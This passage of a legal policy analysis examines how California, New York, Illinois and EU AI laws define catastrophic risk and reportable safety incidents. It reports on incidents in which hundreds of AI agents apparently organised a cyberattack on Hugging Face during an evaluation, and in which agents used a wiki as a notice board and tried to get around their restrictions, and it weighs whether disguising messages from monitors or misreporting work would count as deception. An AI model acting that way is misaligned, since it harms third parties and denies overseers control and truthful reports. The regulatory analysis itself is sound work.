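The acts require deception of the model's developer, so deceiving Hugging Face would not be enough. Similarly, the malicious package in Anthropic's case may have deceived the people who installed it without deceiving Anthropic. A message board is not deceptive just because nobody authorised it. If the agents disguised their messages to get past OpenAI's monitoring, or gave false accounts of their work, that would be much stronger evidence of deception.

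The acts' exemption for evaluations probably doesn't apply here, though OpenAI might also point out that all this happened during one. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which most naturally refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. If any test of a dangerous ability counted, the exemption would cover some of the events that the state most needs to know about, since developers often first see such behaviour in tests.

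The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The acts give no baseline, but the developer's previous assessment is the obvious comparison. Few developers would have assumed that hundreds of isolated agents would organise an attack on an outside company, so the event should have raised OpenAI's estimate. The agents seem to have been curious about a scoring system rather than intent on hurting people, which makes the increase somewhat smaller. But an agent willing to break into a company out of curiosity might also break into a hospital.

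On balance, the Hugging Face attack would be reportable if the records show real concealment from OpenAI. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, the report was due by August 4 under California's 15-day limit, although the company could argue that it discovered the deception later than the attack.

On the looser reading of a catastrophic risk that "materialises", any harm from the kind of attack the developer feared is reportable. A developer that already saw a material risk of a much larger cyberattack by its agents might therefore have to report this one. The attack would also have been reportable as a loss of control if it had injured even one person, for example by shutting down a clinic's computers.

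OpenAI has an internal plan for such decisions. Staff first identify and investigate possible safety incidents under the company's own, broader definitions. The company then analyses whether the law requires a report. This sensibly allows staff to investigate an incident seriously even if it falls outside the statute. However, the company makes the first judgement about words such as "deceptive" and "materially increased", and outsiders may never learn how it interpreted them.

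### What the state has received

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported any of these incidents to California under SB 53. Public information about the attacks comes from the companies, Hugging Face, outside investigators and the press, not from the state's reporting system.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a confidential online portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers report critical safety incidents and submit regular summaries of risks from internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents there. The page does not include the number of reports or any guidance on the disputed terms in the definition.

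The summaries of internal-use risks could be the most revealing documents about the July attack, since evaluating a model before release is internal use. Like the incident reports, they are exempt from public-records requests. The Attorney General and Cal OES may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets, cybersecurity and similar concerns, so other officials might know more than the public does.

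Cal OES will produce the first official summary in 2027. The act requires an annual report "beginning January 1, 2027", which could mean that the first report is due on that day or at any time that year. The second reading seems more likely because the next section, which requires a review by the Department of Technology, sets a firm deadline with the words "on or before January 1, 2027". The Attorney General must also begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports in 2027.

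The Cal OES summary may contain little about the Hugging Face attack even if OpenAI reported it. The agency must anonymise and aggregate the information, and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. There are so few frontier developers that even a short description of an attack by hundreds of agents would identify the company, so the agency may publish little more than totals.

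The summary will also cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The agency must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. If a developer decides that an event is not reportable and the agency does not review an outsider's report of it, the event will not appear in the total.

Cal OES may already have the best evidence of how companies interpret the definition, because a developer that reports an incident must explain why it counts as a critical safety incident. The act does not require the agency to publish those explanations, even in anonymised form.

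## Should the definition be widened, and who could change it?

Large cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help are the best candidate for inclusion in the definition. The enacted conduct list omits these attacks, which depend on abilities that frontier models are only now acquiring. The case for adding slow social harms is weaker, because a duty on individual developers would do little to prevent them. Only legislators can change the definition, although New York's regulator could settle the meaning of some of its unclear words.

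### Why keep the definition narrow?

A developer has to assess a catastrophic risk before anyone gets hurt, and it can use the conduct list to decide what to test. For example, it can ask chemists to check whether its model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. No comparable test exists for "any large harm". Whether a model's mistake would cause a deadly blackout depends on which utility installs the model, who checks its commands and how many hospitals have generators, and the developer may not know any of this.

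Companies that face penalties also need to know what the law expects of them. California's legislators applied this principle to who is covered. *California SB 53* (2025) requires the Department of Technology's yearly review to consider whether a company can tell, before it trains a model, that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The same reasoning supports clear limits on what a covered company has to assess.

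Defenders of a narrow definition would also reserve these duties for harms that other law handles badly. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory, so a utility that gives an unreliable model control of its switches already answers to a regulator. No US law requires a regulator to check, before release, whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen. The California working group's advice to focus on marginal risk supports limiting the duties in this way, as does the legislature's finding in favour of "targeted interventions".

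Finally, a safety team has limited time, and if it must write about every way a general-purpose model could contribute to a disaster, it may write only one paragraph on each. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) similarly says that concentrating reports to the authorities on serious incidents has "an important filtering function", without which officials would receive many reports that need no action.

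### Why widen it?

A bomb would harm the 51 people in the theatre as much as a nerve agent would. If the laws exist to prevent mass casualties, a developer that foresees both attacks should have to assess both. The Institute for Law & AI's criticism of the whistleblower section rests on the same idea, because an employee who warns of an enormous attack may lose protection if a human would direct it.

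A closed list also misses dangers that legislators didn't foresee. SB 1047 offers some evidence of this. Its list had no item for evading control, though its residual clause could have made up for the omission. The enacted laws have no such clause, so they don't cover a new danger until legislators notice it and agree on wording.

Kasirzadeh, Kulveit and colleagues would go further, because the catastrophes they describe could build up without any single disaster. Their arguments make a clearer case for research and public policy on gradual harm than for a longer conduct list for developers.

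### How the two sides answer each other

Defenders of the narrow definition can reply to the argument about equal harm that different laws cover different harms, depending on who can prevent them. An aviation regulator, for example, does not neglect the victims of car crashes. This reply is good for an ordinary bomb if the model adds little to what a bomber could already find, but weak for a cyberattack that a hacker directs, because the developer is well placed to test and restrict the model's cyberattack capabilities, while criminal law mostly applies after the attack.

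Legislators could close that gap without a catch-all. CalChamber's coalition objected in 2025 that ordinary software can also "assist" in a cyberattack. The cyber item could address this by requiring "expert-level assistance", as the weapons item already does. That would exclude ordinary software such as word processors and give developers a definite ability to test for.

Supporters of a wider definition answer the argument about advance assessment by pointing out that the acts cover only foreseeable and material risks, so nobody would have to predict the unforeseeable. They add that large companies already assess wider dangers, as OpenAI does with manipulation. But a company that assesses a danger voluntarily does not risk a penalty for doing it badly, and almost any cause of a disaster can look foreseeable afterwards.

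The closed list isn't very clear, which weakens the argument from clarity. Lawyers can already disagree about what "cyberattack", "incident" and "evading the control" mean. A narrow definition with undefined words can leave a company less certain than a wider one whose terms are well defined.

Experience so far slightly supports the view that a narrow definition can handle unforeseen dangers. Many people were surprised when hundreds of agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, but the attack fitted the existing item on unsupervised cyberattacks. However, that is only one year of experience. Legislators can add to the list after a new kind of disaster, but the duty to look for danger is most useful before the disaster happens.

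### Was SB 1047's residual clause too vague?

The clause in Wiener's bill covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity to the listed ones. The bill cited "novel threats" to justify this approach, but a critic could fairly ask how a company should compare unlike harms, such as a stolen election and 60 deaths. The bill also set no number for "mass casualties", one of the standards for comparison.

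*Johnson v. United States* (2015) gives this objection some legal weight. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down the residual clause of a federal sentencing law, which followed a list of named crimes and added any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how much risk was enough. A developer under SB 1047 would similarly have had to imagine a future harm and guess whether it was grave enough.

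*Johnson* is only partly comparable. It concerned prison sentences, and courts tolerate more uncertainty in civil laws such as SB 1047. The court also accepted that a law may apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. SB 1047's $500 million figure would have helped with financial comparisons, and some cases, such as a blackout that killed thousands, would have been easy to judge.

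The clause was probably too vague for a law that could keep a product off the market. It would be more tolerable in a disclosure law such as SB 53, especially if a new version used that act's numbers. Even after the clause was removed, the Chamber of Progress still called SB 53's July 2025 definition vague.

### Which design would catch which harms?

The table compares four ways to widen coverage:

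- **Residual clause:** add SB 1047's clause to the enacted definition, free of the single-incident rule.
- **Thresholds only:** keep the numbers and the single-incident rule, but delete the conduct list.
- **Adding up:** keep the list, but count related incidents together over a year.
- **EU "serious incident":** require a report after one death or certain other harms, with no minimum number of casualties.

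| Harm that the enacted definition omits or probably omits | Residual clause | Thresholds only | Adding up | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's mistake causes a blackout with 90 deaths | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |
| A hacker directs a cyberattack that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| A chatbot contributes to 60 suicides in a year | Arguable | Probably not | No | Yes, if it helped cause a death |
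| An unsupervised model takes $1.2 billion in small frauds | Arguable | Probably not | Yes | Arguable |
| False messages change an election result | Arguable | No | No | Only if they breach a duty that protects fundamental rights |

A residual clause covers the most kinds of harm in advance, but its limits are hard to predict. Companies and the state would disagree about the "arguable" entries.

Deleting the list would replace that uncertainty with a very broad duty. Engineers, doctors and pilots all ask general-purpose models for advice, and bad advice could contribute to a bridge collapse or a plane crash. The developer would have to consider each kind of use in which one mistake could hurt more than 50 people. It could dismiss some of these uses because the risk is not foreseeable or not material, but only after considering them. The wider definition would still miss most slow harms.

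Counting related incidents together is the narrowest change, and it works best for fraud. The federal hacking statute shows that the count can be limited to one year, at least for losses that have already happened. Legislators would also have to define "related", and a shared plan is a sensible test.

If this design were combined with the deletion of the list, the law would no longer be about catastrophes. ChatGPT has roughly 800 million weekly users, so a fault that seriously injured one in 16 million of them would injure 50 people, and a slightly higher rate would pass the threshold. Nearly any defect in a popular product could then count as a catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks of AI models as ordinary consumer products may find that reasonable.

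### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
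- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition governs reporting after harm has happened, so its closest American counterpart is the definition of "critical safety incident". The AI Act uses a separate term, "systemic risk", for the dangers a company must assess in advance.

The infrastructure item covers only irreversible disruption. The European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk AI systems gives examples such as a destroyed substation that would take years to replace, or lost patient records that nobody can reconstruct. A blackout like the one in 2003, which ended within days, would probably not qualify under this item. It would still be a serious incident if the model's mistake led to one death.

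A repeat of the CrowdStrike accident might count as serious harm to property instead. Under the draft, this depends on whether the damage stops the property from being used for its intended purpose, and the suggested threshold is a loss above 5 percent of the purchase price. Repairs averaging $118 would be about 12 percent of the price of a $1,000 computer. A company could reply that the computers worked again after repair, and the draft lists permanence as a factor. The draft expressly excludes the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models, so it is only a guide to how the Commission might read the same words in that duty.

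The draft includes serious psychological disease among its examples of serious harm to health, while the American acts leave open whether such illness counts. It also defines causation broadly. Under the draft, if a system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes a harmful decision, the system has indirectly caused the harm.

A wider definition would obviously require more reports. A popular chatbot might be connected to many deaths, and its developer would have to investigate which of them it helped cause. Mistakes can also be expensive. Maximum fines under the EU's AI Act depend on the violation, and the highest is €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

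Even without a casualty minimum, the definition excludes dangerous events that cause none of the listed harms. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a notice board between May and July. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit flaws in the site. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent the EU an incident report by September 2026. Because there were no known deaths or injuries, US state law would probably require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself. OpenAI may have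 reported to the Commission out of caution, so its report does not prove that the AI Act required one.

### What the EU code of practice adds

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of victims. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns this definition into a procedure for companies that choose to sign it.

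Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the code lists examples, including major accidents; threats to infrastructure, public mental health, economic security and democratic processes; and the concentration of power. A signatory develops and analyses scenarios for each risk it identifies as systemic, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

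This combination is a good answer to the dispute over lists. The four named risks give companies a starting point, and the search gives them a chance to notice unlisted dangers. It is also less demanding than a residual clause, because a company can examine a danger and conclude that it isn't systemic. That leeway is also a weakness, because a developer could argue that emotional dependence on a chatbot is not specific to the most advanced models, since older and simpler chatbots also cause it, and then do no further work on it.

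The code sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

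The cybersecurity row fills a gap in the American definitions, which make the theft of model weights reportable only once someone is hurt. Samwald and colleagues also reduce the burden of reporting repeated harms by letting companies combine similar incidents from the same reporting period into one report.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty, and American business groups make the same objection to broad definitions. The public may also see less of the results than in California, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

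Official enforcement has backed the code only since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained its powers over providers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, some of them about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It is too early to know whether the wider search finds dangers that a fixed list would miss.

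### When a threshold protects the developer

A wider definition does not always protect the public more. In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in Illinois, which would have used a similar threshold to limit developers' liability to victims.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model's unsupervised conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol before release, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Accepting the EU code's safety requirements was one way to qualify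 for this protection.

Suppose a careless but not reckless developer meets SB 3444's conditions, and its model helps someone carry out a chemical attack. The victims could sue for negligence if the attack injured 99 people, but the bill would protect the developer if it injured 100. Passing the threshold in SB 53 gives a company more duties, while in SB 3444 it would have removed a legal risk. Deleting the conduct list from SB 53 would therefore extend the duty to assess, but deleting it from SB 3444 would have extended the developer's protection to every sufficiently large harm.

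The bill also had no single-incident rule, so a developer facing 100 separate injury claims could have argued that together they were one critical harm, as long as the injuries came from listed conduct. Under SB 53, the state would be the side wanting to add them together.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend on the company's state of mind. Her objection is persuasive, particularly since the bill would have removed ordinary negligence claims in the worst cases. Under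 federal nuclear law, by contrast, those responsible for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence give up some of their defences.

Anthropic backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which paired a catastrophic-risk threshold of 50 or more casualties with separate rules for children. Developers would have been liable if a model caused one child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Separate rules are another way to cover an omitted harm, and they avoid calling a single death a catastrophe.

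The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) status page. Illinois enacted SB 315 about six weeks later, without this protection from liability.

### Who could change the definition?

California's legislature would have to pass a new act to widen the definition of catastrophic risk, amending it in both the Business and Professions Code and the whistleblower section of the Labor Code. The Department of Technology's yearly review will not prompt that change, because it concerns only which models and companies SB 53 covers. The department could still comment on the definition unasked. Cal OES cannot widen the definition by regulation, because SB 53 lets it make regulations only to designate equivalent federal reporting standards.

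Widening California's definition of catastrophic risk would also leave cities and counties less room to regulate. State law overrides local rules adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but local governments may still be able to regulate dangers outside the current definition.

New York's office within the Department of Financial Services has more influence. Its annual reports, which start in 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the act, and these could include a new definition. The office can also adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It can "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency and fit the act's purpose. Examples in the act include requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident, share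 plans and protocols, and send frameworks to the office.

Neither sentence lets the office add an item to the conduct list. But a rule consistent with the statute could explain what counts as a cyberattack or when several attacks are one incident. That would settle some of the hardest questions about the present definition without amending it.

The power over reporting could reach further, because the New York State Senate did not limit it to information about catastrophic risk. The office might try to require reports on infrastructure accidents, or on thefts of model weights that have not yet hurt anyone. Developers would probably answer that the act's purpose is to deal with catastrophic risks, and that a power to "consider" requirements is not a power to impose them. The first argument is stronger, since a power only to consider rules would be useless. If such a rule survived these objections,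 a large developer that failed to send a required document could face the act's ordinary penalties.

The Illinois emergency agency may recommend changes in its annual reports, starting in 2029. It also issues guidance, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. The agency could use guidance to explain to companies how it reads an unclear term, but not to widen the statute.

If one state widened its definition, the change could affect practice in the other two, because a company that publishes a single framework for all three would probably assess the widest set of dangers everywhere. But it would also end the near-uniformity that makes the three laws easier to follow, and strengthen the case for a single federal rule. The FRONTIER Act's proposed ban on "new substantive obligations" might leave the current definition in place but block a wider one, because duties that a state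 added later would clearly be new. Trahan's alternative would probably allow a wider definition.
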